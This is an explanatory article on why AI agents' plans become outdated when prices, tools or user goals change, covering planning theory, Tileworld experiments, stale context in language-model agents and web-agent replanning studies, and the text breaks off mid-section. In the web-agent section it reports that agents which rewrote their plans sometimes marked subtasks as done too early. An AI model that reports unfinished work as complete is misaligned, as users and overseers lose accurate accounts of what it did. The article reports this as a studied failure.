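# Why AI agents' plans become inaccurate when the environment or the user's goals change

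## How a correct plan becomes wrong

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task over many steps. It observes its surroundings, chooses an action, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a booking service, and reads the result before choosing again. Most agents today run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots. An agent usually works from a plan, which is a sequence or outline of actions that should lead to a goal. It makes the plan with the information available at the time and carries it out later. In the meantime, prices may change or the user may decide they want something else, so a plan that was correct when the agent made it can become wrong before the agent finishes.

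Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference in Lisbon and a hotel near the venue. On Monday morning, the agent finds a €140 fare and an available room five minutes' walk from the venue. It plans to reserve the room, buy the ticket, and add both to the user's calendar.

### What makes a plan valid

In research on automated planning, the state is the set of facts about the environment that matter to the task at a given moment, here the fares, the free rooms and the credit left on the user's card. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold when the agent takes it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. *Plan Repair* (van der Krogt and de Weerdt, 2004) gives the example of checking in for a flight on a trip to Edinburgh. The preconditions are a reservation and the traveller's presence at the right desk, and the effect is a boarding pass. The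 goal is a condition the state must meet when the plan ends.

*Robust Plan Execution with Unexpected Observations* (2020) distinguishes between executable and valid plans. Suppose a plan's actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ take a starting state s₀ through the states s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. The plan is executable if the preconditions of each action aₖ hold in the state just before it, sₖ₋₁. It is valid if the goal also holds in the final state, sₙ.

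When an agent makes a plan, it can only predict the later states, and its predictions rest on a convention from the early days of the field. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a planning program for a robot. Proving after every move that each box was still in place would have been tedious, so Nilsson and Fikes listed only what each action changes and chose to "assume that the unnamed relations remain valid". This greatly reduces search, and it is safe as long as only the robot moves anything. But when an agent plans a trip, airlines, hotels and other travellers also change the environment, and the agent's plan includes none of their actions.

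### Three changes that break a valid plan

The state can change. By Wednesday the €140 fare has risen to €210, while another airline still sells a seat for €160. The preconditions for the purchase still hold, since the seat is for sale and the card has enough credit. The agent buys the ticket and receives a confirmation, but it has missed the goal, because the user asked for the cheapest flight. If the flight had sold out, the purchase would have failed with an error, giving the agent a reason to look again, but a fare rise causes no error.

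An action can stop working as expected even if the fare and the room haven't changed. The booking tool might time out, or the airline might start requiring a passport number when the tool has no field for one. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt list failed actions separately, with a missed train as their example. This is useful because the agent needs a different flight after a fare rise, but a different way to buy the same flight after a tool failure. Failed actions could also be classed as changes of state, since whether the tool works is a fact about the environment. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) recognises only two categories, an unexpected state and a changed goal.

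The goal can also change. On Tuesday the user writes that she will travel a day later. The Monday fare is still on offer, the tool works, and every action in the plan would succeed, but the agent would buy a ticket for the wrong day. Rechecking the airline's website would not reveal the problem, because the only evidence of it is in the user's message.

A plan can also be wrong from the start. The agent may have misread an evening flight as a morning one, or picked a hotel near a different conference centre. If the plan would have succeeded had the agent carried it all out instantly on Monday morning, a later change broke it; otherwise, the planning was at fault. The two cases can look identical afterwards, because both leave the user with a bad booking. An agent's own errors can also build up over a long run in which nothing outside changes, as the simulated business Vending-Bench shows.

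### Checking and correcting

Monitoring means checking, while the plan is under way, whether the facts and goals it relies on still hold. In *Planning and acting in the real world*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, Lascarides distinguishes action monitoring, which checks only whether the next action is feasible, from plan monitoring, which checks all the remaining actions. An agent that monitors only the next action will pay for the room in Lisbon and then discover that the flight is no longer available. Plan monitoring would have caught this before the payment, and it can also detect opportunities, such as a new, cheaper flight.

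Replanning replaces the old plan with a new one made from the current state. Plan repair changes only the broken part. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt describe repair as alternating between removing actions that no longer fit the situation and adding actions needed to reach the goal. Fox and colleagues found that repair kept more of the old plan than replanning did and could produce the new plan more efficiently.

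Keeping the old plan has value once other things depend on it. The room may be non-refundable, and the user may have told colleagues when she will arrive. *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026) reports that after an attraction on a travel itinerary closed, replanning from the old plan kept 81% of the itinerary, compared with 35% when replanning from scratch.

### Why long plans fail sooner

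A simple calculation shows how much the length of a plan matters. Suppose that each step relies on one fact of its own, that the agent checks all these facts at the outset, and that each fact has a 1% chance of changing during each step, independently of the others. The fact behind step 1 has one chance to change before the agent uses it, so it still holds with probability 0.99. The fact behind step 2 has two chances, which gives 0.99², and the fact behind step n has n. The plan goes through only if all of them hold, so the probabilities multiply:

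0.99 × 0.99² × … × 0.99ⁿ = 0.99^(1 + 2 + … + n) = 0.99^(n(n+1)/2)

A ten-step plan contains 55 chances for something to change, and a twenty-step plan contains 210. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of chances because the added steps wait longest before the agent carries them out.

If the agent checks each fact one step before using it, and corrects the plan whenever the fact has changed, each fact has only one step in which to change unnoticed. The probability that no fact in the plan changes unnoticed is then 0.99ⁿ.

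| Steps in the plan | Facts checked only at the outset | Each fact checked one step before use |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 95% |
| 10 | 58% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 40 | 0.03% | 67% |

The unchecked plan falls below even odds at 12 steps, the checked one at 69.

In the model, a changed fact never changes back, any change makes its step fail, checks use no resources and are always accurate, and a working correction is always available. The last assumption is the most optimistic. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) tests travel agents on 500 itineraries with one disruption each. In 125 of them, the disruption affects a hotel that the request requires, so the correct response is to refuse. The designers chose that share, and it is not an estimate for real trips. If a quarter of the changes that the agent catches have no remedy, the 82% for twenty steps drops to about 52%.

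It is also doubtful that the facts change independently. An airline strike, for example, cancels the flight and fills the hotels on the same day. In the extreme case, a single event with a 1% chance at each step changes all the facts at once. An unchecked ten-step plan then succeeds whenever the event doesn't occur, which is 90% of the time, compared with 58% in the table. Checking one step ahead does not raise that figure, because the event always invalidates the step the agent is about to take. Checking does limit the damage to that one step, provided the agent still has an alternative. After a strike it may not, since the alternatives tend to fail along with the original.

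Checks also take time, and facts can change while a check is running. If a check takes as long as a step and reports the facts as they were when it began, each fact can change unnoticed over the length of two steps. The figures then become 0.99²ⁿ, or 82% for ten steps and 67% for twenty.

*Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (Boutilier, 2013; first presented in 2000) gives a formula for deciding whether a check is worth making. The value of a check is the probability that the fact has failed, multiplied by how much better the best plan available after a warning would be than running into the failure without one. If there is a 5% chance that the flight has sold out, and a warning today would save the user €60, the check is worth €3. Timing complicates this. Boutilier's example is a traffic jam on a road that the driver will not reach for hours. The jam may clear by itself,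 so an early check can be wasted, but a driver who learns of the jam while sitting in it has few good options left.

Like the calculation above, Boutilier's analysis assumed that each action has one precondition and that failures are independent. Boutilier called an extension to correlated failures critical for many applications. Even with these simplifying assumptions, finding the best schedule of checks for a three-step plan with a 1% failure rate took 2.7 hours on a computer of the time. A shortcut that treated each precondition separately took under six seconds and came within about 5% of the best value on average. Reconsidering a plan too often can also hurt an agent's performance, an effect that researchers measured in a simulated world called Tileworld.

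### Where a language-model agent keeps its plan

A language model by itself turns text into more text. The software around it, called a scaffold or harness, makes it an agent. According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit, the model first receives the user's request, general instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the history so far. It replies with text or a request to use a tool. The scaffold runs any requested tool and adds the result to the history, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. GitHub documents the same loop for its command-line agent, which sends the conversation history to the model on every turn. The model's context is the text it can see when it chooses its next action.

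In this pattern, known as a ReAct loop, the model reasons in words, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and defined the context at step t as the list of everything observed and done so far, (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). Reasoning does not change the environment. It only adds a line to this list that the model can use in later choices. With PaLM-540B, the model used in the paper, the agent often got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

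Such an agent may keep its plan in a written to-do list, which it updates as it works. It may mention the plan only in its reasoning, for example by noting that the hotel comes before the flight. Or it may state no plan and simply choose one action after another. Written lists are becoming less common in at least one widely used product, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It provides list-keeping tools by default only for Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, because newer ones keep track of multi-step work without them.

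An unwritten plan is harder to monitor because a program cannot check preconditions that nobody has listed. *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) describes this problem in ReAct-style agents, which record the state informally, scattered through free text. An implicit plan may also be very short. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) looked for signs of the final answer inside models as they reasoned step by step. On tasks such as counting digits, the precise answer emerged only one step before the end. These tasks were reasoning puzzles, so the result is weak evidence about how far ahead an agent plans when booking a trip.

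An agent that decides afresh at every step can still have an outdated plan, because it decides from its context, which is a record of the past. When it is booking a flight, for example, the context may contain both Monday's fare and Wednesday's, and both the instruction to fly on the 12th and the later one that moved the trip to the 13th. As the context grows, the model recalls its contents less accurately, which *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026) calls context rot. Scaffolds therefore summarise long histories, a process known as compaction. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation, including ones that still apply.

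*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) defines a tool result as stale if it is still in the agent's context but no longer matches what the agent would get by reading the same source again. In the paper's example, an agent reads that a shop ships orders of 100 or more for free. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 in the shop's files. When asked about an order of 60, the agent answers that the order does not qualify for free shipping.

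An experiment tested how often agents answer incorrectly when a file changes after they read it. It used 40 questions whose answers were in a set of files. For each question, one or more sentences that the answer depended on were replaced with false ones, and the test software restored the originals as soon as the agent had read the false versions. All three models answered every question correctly when the files were correct from the start. With the switch, Claude Sonnet 5 got 20 right, GLM 5.2 got 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 24. Telling the agents that the file had changed raised the scores to 26, 23 and 31, respectively. The records for GLM 5.2 show that the gain was modest because the agent did not always reread the file after the notice. It was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it did, and usually wrong in the others. The test forces a change at the worst possible moment, so the scores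 do not estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use.

Facts about the user become outdated in the same way. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise that a stored fact about a user no longer holds, and whether they then act on the new situation. The best model in the May 2026 evaluation scored 55.2%. Models often accepted questions that assumed the old situation, even when they could retrieve the newer information.

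Liu and colleagues also built a remedy called Concord, a software layer that tracks where each observation came from and updates or removes it when the source changes. With it, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly. But Concord does not revise summaries, plans or decisions that the agent has already derived from the old observation. In the Lisbon case, it could replace €140 with €210 in the context, but the to-do list would still include buying that ticket.

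## Tileworld: how often an agent should reconsider its plan

An agent with accurate, up-to-date information still has to decide when to rethink its plan. Thinking takes time, and the world can change in the meantime. An agent that rarely reconsiders may keep following a plan that can no longer succeed, while one that reconsiders constantly may get little done. In the early 1990s, researchers began measuring this trade-off in a simple simulated world called Tileworld.

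*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot in a changing, unpredictable grid of tiles, holes and obstacles. The robot scores points by pushing tiles into holes, which appear and vanish at rates the experimenter sets. A hole may vanish when the robot is halfway to it, or another may open nearby.

Tileworld is deliberately artificial so that an experimenter can double the rate at which the environment changes, keep everything else the same, run the same agent again, and attribute the difference in score to the rate of change. Nobody can do this with the fares on a real booking service. Pollack and Ringuette needed that control because they hypothesized that the best strategy for deciding when to think depends on the environment.

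### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld without tiles, where the agent scored by reaching a hole. The agent automatically knew the state of the whole grid, and its plan was always a correct route to one hole. Each plan was therefore sound when the agent made it, and only later changes could spoil it.

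They varied the rate of change, which is the number of steps the world takes for each step of the agent. They also varied the planning time, which is the number of steps the agent takes to make a plan while holes continue to appear and vanish. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score it could have achieved, so an agent that reached every hole would have an effectiveness of 1.

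A bold agent finishes its current plan before making another, while a cautious agent makes a new plan before every step. Suppose planning takes four time units, moving one square takes one, and the nearest hole is ten squares away. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 14 time units. The cautious agent plans ten times and arrives after 50, when the hole may be gone. But if the hole vanishes just after the agents set off, the bold agent still walks to the empty square, while the cautious one changes course.

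Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when it changed quickly and planning took little time. Schut and Wooldridge ran a similar comparison in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), on a grid 20 squares wide. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better until the world took about 28 steps for each of the agent's, and the cautious agent did better after that. At that rate, a hole lasts 9 to 34 of the agent's steps, which is roughly the time it takes to walk across the grid. When each plan took four steps to make, the cautious agent's performance fell the most, because it planned most often.

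Surprisingly, the bold agent sometimes led even when planning took no time. This may be because a cautious agent can keep switching between targets, wasting the steps it has already taken.

Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that stuck to their plans but reconsidered when a relevant event occurred, such as the target hole vanishing or a nearer one appearing. These agents did better than purely bold ones because they could drop a hopeless plan without replanning at every step. Relevant events are easy to recognise in Tileworld, since each plan has one target and the agent sees every hole. A travel plan depends on many more facts, and the agent may not notice when one of them changes.

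In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and build stockpiles of tiles. Pollack compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs for each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered its plan before completing it, while the least committed one stopped to consider every change it noticed.

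The most committed agent did better than the least committed one at every rate of change, although the difference was not statistically significant in the slowest and fastest worlds. Its advantage first grew and then shrank as the world sped up. Pollack's explanation is that an agent in a slow world has time to think anyway. As changes come faster, the agent has more options and less time to consider them, so it gains more by ignoring most of them. In a very fast world, the agent completes few tasks, and each missed opportunity matters more.

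Pollack found no rate of change at which commitment did harm, but Kinny and Georgeff did find one. Planning time may explain the difference, since commitment did harm in Kinny and Georgeff's simpler world only when planning was quick. Pollack's strategy also let the agent interrupt its plan for a sufficiently important new option.

### Letting the agent choose

In all these experiments, the designer decided in advance how often the agent would reconsider. Schut and Wooldridge built an adaptive agent that decides at each step. It compares the distance to its target with a rough estimate of how close a newly opened hole might be, and reconsiders if

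distance to target ≥ average distance to a square on the grid ÷ expected number of new holes since it last reconsidered

If the average distance is 10 squares and the agent expects two new holes, the right-hand side is 5. An agent 4 squares from its target keeps going, and an agent 7 squares away reconsiders.

When planning took no time, the adaptive agent beat both the bold and the cautious one at every rate of change. As planning took longer, its effectiveness came close to the bold agent's, though it took far fewer steps. It may have lost its advantage in effectiveness because the rule Schut and Wooldridge used in Tileworld leaves out the time spent thinking, which their general theory weighs against the benefit. They also gave the agent the rate at which holes appear, and kept it fixed. An agent outside a simulation would have to estimate that rate, which may change.

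In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, Simari and Parsons asked how far this adaptive agent falls short of the best possible behaviour. In principle, one can calculate the best action for every possible state of the world in advance, so that the agent only looks up the current state and has no plan that could become outdated. But an n × n grid has n² × 2^(n²) states, because the agent can be on any square and each square may or may not contain a hole. That is about a million states for a 4 × 4 grid and more than 10¹⁶ for a 7 × 7 grid.

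Simari and Parsons therefore used approximations, such as considering only the three nearest holes. On the 7 × 7 grid, the best approximation beat the adaptive agent even when planning took that agent no time. On a 20 × 20 grid, the adaptive agent did much better in slowly changing worlds and was never worse. Planning and reconsidering is therefore a useful compromise when there are too many possible situations to prepare for them all.

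### When thinking again is worth the cost

A simple formula captures the trade-off. An agent should reconsider when

p × L > C

Here p is the probability that the plan is now wrong, L is the loss from following a wrong plan instead of the one the agent would find by reconsidering, and C is the cost of thinking, including any delay. This formula has the same form as Boutilier's formula for the value of a check, but it also includes the cost of working out what to do next.

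Suppose the Lisbon travel plan has a 2% chance of going wrong each hour, that following a wrong plan would cost the user €50, and that reconsidering costs €4. After four hours, the probability that the plan is wrong is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. The expected loss is €3.88, so the agent should carry on. After five hours the probability is 9.6% and the expected loss is €4.80, so it should reconsider. Other values give very different intervals:

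| Chance of going wrong, per hour | Cost of reconsidering | Reconsider after |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | €4 | 5 hours |
| 2% | €0.50 | 1 hour |
| 2% | €30 | 46 hours |
| 10% | €4 | 1 hour |

The formula produces a cautious agent when thinking costs little or the environment changes quickly. It produces a bold one when thinking costs a lot, since the agent may well finish the trip's bookings within 46 hours. The formula also explains why relevant events are useful. If the airline emails about a schedule change, p might jump from 2% to 60%. The expected loss would then be €30, so the agent should reconsider at once, whatever the timetable.

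The formula ignores timing. If the agent reconsiders at noon but buys nothing until evening, the plan can go wrong again in between, so it is often better to reconsider just before an action that is hard to undo. The formula also assumes that the agent can finish thinking before its new plan expires. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (2026) describes route-planning problems where this assumption fails because planning took milliseconds and some plans stayed valid for even less time. An agent that replans whenever its plan expires could stay at the start forever. Gaia2, a test of language-model agents, also lets the world change while the agent is thinking.

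Replanning too often can hurt an agent's performance even when the environment pauses while it plans. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from 2024, in a Minecraft-like game called Crafter and in a search through a partly hidden network. They had it write a new plan at every step, at longer fixed intervals, or never. Both environments paused during planning, yet the agent did best when it replanned at intermediate intervals. In the network search, the agent that planned at every step backtracked most. Paglieri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for instability to those for computation and delay, because an agent that keeps changing its plan can undo its own work. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same general pattern.

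When asked to plan only if necessary, the model tended to plan either always or never. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, first on examples and then by trial and error in Crafter, with a penalty for each planning token. The smaller model slightly outscored the 70B model without this training, 0.387 to 0.379, while generating 85% fewer tokens. These models are old by 2026 standards, so the best planning intervals may differ for current ones.

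### Repairing a plan or starting again

Once an agent decides to reconsider, it must choose how much of the plan to change. The main argument for repair over replanning is stability, since other people may already rely on the old plan. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) cites an example from Fox and colleagues' experiments. In one planning problem, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions, while replanning changed 66.0%.

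The argument for planning from scratch is that repairing the old plan can miss a better one. If the flight to Lisbon is cancelled, a repair might find a later flight and keep the hotel, when it would be better to take a train and stay near the station. Tewari cites a proof by Nebel and Koehler that repair is also no easier than planning from scratch in the worst case, and that trying to change as little of the plan as possible can be harder.

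The benchmark in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* compares three ways of revising a travel itinerary. The first uses a language model to extract the traveller's requirements and a mathematical solver to build a new itinerary. The second repairs the old itinerary with a conventional planning program and no language model. In the third, a language model edits the old itinerary directly. The table shows the results for the first and third methods with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The share kept is an average over successful repairs.

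| Method | Success, one disruption | Itinerary kept | Success, several disruptions | Itinerary kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning with a solver | 97.0% | 65% | 93.0% | 57% |
| Repair program | 96.8% | 93% | 89.0% | 87% |
| Direct editing | 87.8% | 93% | 67.0% | 86% |

With one disruption, the repair program matched replanning and kept far more of the itinerary. With several at once, the repair program solved 178 of the 200 cases (89%), and replanning with Gemini solved 186 (93%). Replanning with DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash succeeded less often than the repair program, in 85.5% and 84.0% of cases. Gemini's lead is fragile because the repair program hit a five-minute time limit in 12 of its 22 failures, and solving eight of those cases would have produced a tie.

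Direct editing performed worst when a flight, a hotel and an attraction all became unavailable. Gemini succeeded in only 19 of those 50 cases. A small change to one part of the plan can cause a conflict in another, and the editor had a limited number of attempts to fix it.

### A threshold theory

In November 2026, Tewari, of the investment firm Omega Venture Partners, proposed a mathematical theory of this choice. The theory starts with an agent discovering that it can no longer carry out some of its remaining actions. This also affects every action that depends on them. If the flight is gone, for example, the airport transfer may no longer make sense. Tewari calls the affected share of the plan the depth, d, which runs from 0 to 1.

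The agent can repair the plan, replace it, or abandon the goal, which includes handing the task back to the user. The values of the options are:

repair = V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ × n × δ_R(d)

replan = V − c_P − σ × n × δ_P

abandon = W

V is the value of the best plan still available, and Δ(d) is how much worse the repaired plan is. The agent loses c_R(d) by making the repair and c_P by making a new plan. The old plan has n remaining actions, and δ_R(d) and δ_P measure how much of it repairing and replanning change, respectively. The stability price, σ, is the loss each changed action causes the people or systems that rely on the old plan. W is what the agent gets by abandoning the goal.

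Tewari assumes that repairing a plan takes almost no effort when the damage is slight, and that the effort, the loss of quality and the number of changes all grow with the damage. Replanning takes the same effort however deep the damage is, and changes at least as much of the plan as repair does. Repairing a completely broken plan is no better than replacing it, leaving aside the penalty for changing the plan. The advantage of repair therefore shrinks steadily as the damage deepens, so there is at most one point at which the better choice switches from repair to replanning.

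Tewari's illustrative values show how the stability penalty, the value subtracted for each changed action, moves that point. The best available plan is worth 40 and has 30 actions. Replanning subtracts 3 and changes 80% of the plan, or 24 actions. If half the plan is damaged, repair subtracts 2.6 and yields a plan worth 2.8 less than the best one, for a net value of 34.6. Without a stability penalty, replanning is better, with a net value of 37. A penalty of 0.25 per changed action lowers replanning's net value by 6, to 31. Repair changes fewer than four actions, so its net value falls only to 33.6 and it becomes the better choice.

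If abandoning the goal is worth 30, the same values give these thresholds:

| Cost of each changed action | Repair if damage is below | Above that |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | Replan |
| 0.25 | 65% | Replan |
| 0.50 | 64% | Abandon |

In the last row, a new plan would disrupt others so much that it is worth less than giving up.

Plans with independent parts are also easier to repair, because a failure affects fewer actions. If 30 actions form a single chain in which each depends on the one before, a failure at a random point affects 15.5 actions on average, including the failed one. If the same actions form three separate chains of ten, the average is 5.5. Tewari notes that these figures are upper limits, since a good substitute for the failed action can leave the later ones intact.

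Tewari also proves that as the effort of replanning approaches zero, the only reason to stick to a damaged plan is that others rely on it. Language-model agents can write new plans with little effort, so an agent that follows the theory will replan after almost every disturbance unless its designer adds a penalty for changing plans. If small repairs also take almost no effort, the agent may still repair minor damage instead of replanning.

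When disruptions keep coming, some boldness is optimal. Because every revision uses resources, the agent should tolerate small mismatches and keep following a plan it would not choose if it were starting over. The theory also assumes that each repair makes the plan harder to carry out, as quick fixes do in software. The agent should eventually stop patching and rebuild the plan if this added difficulty grows large enough, but patching forever can be optimal if it stays small.

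An agent benefits from measuring the damage to its plan only if the result could change its decision. If it knows the damage is almost certainly deep, it can replan without measuring, provided a new plan is worth more than giving up.

Tewari did not test the theory on language-model agents. A computer check of 1.6 million cases found no violations of the basic results, which supports the mathematics but cannot show that real agents meet its assumptions. Tewari also found that the theory broadly fits the results of Fox and colleagues and of *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*. But Tewari did not estimate any of the theory's quantities from the data, and the comparison relies partly on Gemini's narrow lead in the cases with several disruptions.

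The assumption that small repairs take little computation is doubtful for language models. In the travel benchmark, Gemini used about 23,500 tokens per case to edit an itinerary with one disruption, compared with about 1,400 for replanning. The token counts understate the computation used for replanning, because the solver did most of it without using tokens, but they still show that a small change to a plan can take a lot of computation.

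The basic version of the theory defines damage as actions that the agent can no longer carry out. After a fare rise or a change of travel date, the agent can still carry out every action in the Lisbon plan, so the damage is zero and the agent has no reason under this version to change the plan. The version for repeated disruptions covers plans that the agent can still carry out but that no longer fit the environment. The agent revises such a plan once the mismatch is large enough. But this version assumes that the agent knows how large the mismatch is, which it does not know if it has not rechecked the fare.

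## Web agents with written plans: whether revising the plan helps

Many web agents write down their plans, so researchers can test directly whether revising a plan helps. A web agent works through a browser, clicking links, filling in forms and reading pages. In a common design, one model call writes the plan and others carry it out.

*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) divides a web agent's work between a planner and an executor. The planner turns the user's request into a short list of subgoals. For each subgoal, the executor reads the current page and chooses a concrete action, such as clicking a particular link. The two jobs are separate because a single model that has to plan and also choose each action often fails to keep track of the overall goal.

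### Three schedules for revising a plan

A static plan stays the same until the task ends. With triggered replanning, the planner writes a new plan only when the executor runs into a problem. With every-step replanning, it writes a new plan after each action.

One of Erdogan and colleagues' tasks is to follow the top contributor to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The planner starts with two subgoals, which are to open the Contributors section and then to identify the top contributor and follow them. Under a static plan, the executor opens the section and has to work out who has contributed most. Triggered replanning works the same way unless something goes wrong. If the list fails to load, the planner might write a new route, such as looking for the most frequent name in the project's history of changes. Under every-step replanning, the planner reads the list as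 soon as it opens and rewrites the remaining subgoal to name the person, so the executor only has to click "Follow".

Successful runs in Erdogan and colleagues' training data averaged about eight actions, so replanning at every step needs roughly eight planner calls, while a static plan needs one. *Agent S2* (2025), an agent that operates a desktop computer, replans less often, after completing each subgoal.

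Naming the person makes the next action easier, but it also makes the plan depend on a fact that can change. In the Lisbon example, the subgoal "buy the cheapest flight" is still correct after the fare rises, but "buy the €140 flight" is not. A planner that includes such details has to keep them up to date.

### Replanning after every step

Erdogan and colleagues compared fixed plans with plans revised after every step on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. The planner and executor were both versions of Llama 3.3 70B, released in 2024. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

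| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 37.0% |
| Untrained, static plan | 14.2% | 23.6% |
| Trained, static plan | 29.6% | 43.6% |
| Trained, new plan after every step | 44.2% | 53.9% |

With the trained executor, the agent solved about 17 more tasks when it replanned at every step than when it used a static plan. Some of that gain may come from training, because the planner that revised its plans had also learned from extra examples of replanning. In the second row, the trained executor did much better with no planner than with an untrained one, which shows the risk of a poor plan.

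Static plans failed mostly on tasks that depended on what a page turned out to contain, such as finding the most recent pending order. The executor was good at concrete steps like sorting a table, but under a static plan it also had to interpret the results. Replanning returned that work to the planner, which now had the page's contents as input. In these cases the website had not changed, but the first plan was incomplete.

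Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, found a much smaller difference between the two schedules. Of 381 tasks from the WebArena benchmark, they kept only the 158 that an agent without a planner had failed in all 25 attempts. They tried four forms of static plan: a numbered list of subgoals, a checklist of requirements, pseudocode (a plan laid out like a computer program) and a prose narrative. For comparison, they ran an agent that wrote a new list at every step. Each setup made five attempts at each task. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, calculated from the study's two component measures, when the same model both planned and acted.

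| Form of plan | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| List, rewritten at every step | 2.1% | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| List, written once | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Checklist, written once | 1.5% | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| Pseudocode, written once | 1.5% | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| Narrative, written once | 3.8% | 2.4% | 5.5% |

Rewriting the list made no difference for GPT-4.1 mini and added about five successes in 790 attempts for each of the other two models. The form of the plan mattered at least as much, although no form was best for every model.

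Rewriting the plan also made two of the models succeed less consistently. Gemini solved 9.5% of the tasks at least once when it rewrote its plan, compared with 5.7% when it kept the first one. But it succeeded in only 39% of its attempts at the tasks it could solve, down from 53%. Agents that rewrote their plans often got stuck in loops, lost track of their progress or marked subtasks as done too early.

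The comparison does not isolate the effect of the schedule, because the agent that rewrote its list planned and acted in a single model call, while the static plans used a separate planner and executor. Zambrano and colleagues did not test triggered replanning. They credit planning with the 45 tasks that at least one setup solved, but some of those successes may be luck, because the setups together made 195 attempts at each task, compared with 25 in the selection round.

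### Replanning after a failure

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested triggered replanning on 104 tasks on live websites. After the executor tried a subgoal, another model call checked whether the page showed the intended result. If the subgoal failed after several attempts, the planner received the history and decided whether to continue from the last successful subgoal or start again. The planner could replan only once per task.

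The researchers also had a reference plan for each task, which let them check whether revised plans came closer to what a person would do. Human experts had already marked the intermediate points that a successful run should pass through. A model turned these points into written steps, and the researchers corrected the steps by hand.

On average, replanning did not bring the plans closer to the human steps. With GPT-5 nano, the main model in the study, plans in ordinary language matched 60.6% of the human steps exactly before replanning and 56.1% afterwards. The researchers also had the model write plans in PDDL, a formal language that gives each action explicit preconditions and effects. Exact matches for those plans fell from 67.7% to 59.0%, and the share of human steps missing from them rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because the planner was instructed to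 list only the remaining steps when it continued an old plan. However, plans in ordinary language showed no such rise.

Success rose substantially after replanning, as did the share of subgoals completed, even though the revised plans looked less like the human ones. The revised plans were easier for the executor to carry out. In one task, the agent had to find deals for the Great Escape amusement park on the Six Flags website. Its formal plan was to open the deals section, select the park and extract the deals, but the executor tried three times to pick the park from a menu and failed each time. The human plan avoided the menu by going to the park's own page. A new plan can similarly help by avoiding a step that the executor cannot do, even when nothing on the site has changed.

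Weak execution limits how much a better plan can help. Even with the human plans, GPT-5 nano succeeded on only 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3%. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions had no effect on the page. These were small, cheap models from 2025, so execution may limit current models less. Replanning also gave the agent extra attempts, which may account for some of the gain.

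The subgoal checks that trigger replanning can also be wrong. The researchers reviewed 50 of them and disagreed with nine. The agent continues with a broken plan after a false report of success, and replaces a working plan after a false report of failure.

In a more predictable setting, triggered replanning saved a lot of computation. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, gave agents questions that required a series of lookups in databases or Wikipedia. One version chose each lookup after seeing the result of the last. The other planned all the lookups at once and replanned only if one failed. The two were about equally accurate, but the second used a third to a half as many tokens. Otani and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found full plans brittle because they gave the agent no way to recover from errors.

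In the database tests, a lookup counted as failed if it returned no valid result. This criterion works when the data are stable, but it would not detect the fare rise in the Lisbon example, which causes no error.

### Whether agents follow their plans

All these methods assume that the written plan affects what the agent does. If the executor ignores the plan, revising it doesn't help. An agent can also follow a bad plan perfectly, so Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, measure how well the plan suits the goal (plan quality) separately from how closely the agent's actions follow the plan (plan adherence).

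*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, September 2026) tested this assumption with three models released that year: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B. In the first condition, the agent worked in a ReAct loop with no written plan. In the second, it wrote a plan and worked in the same loop with the plan in its context, but could depart from it. In the third, the scaffold enforced the plan by giving the agent its steps in order. The tests covered WebArena, recorded web pages from the Mind2Web benchmark, software repairs, and household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld.

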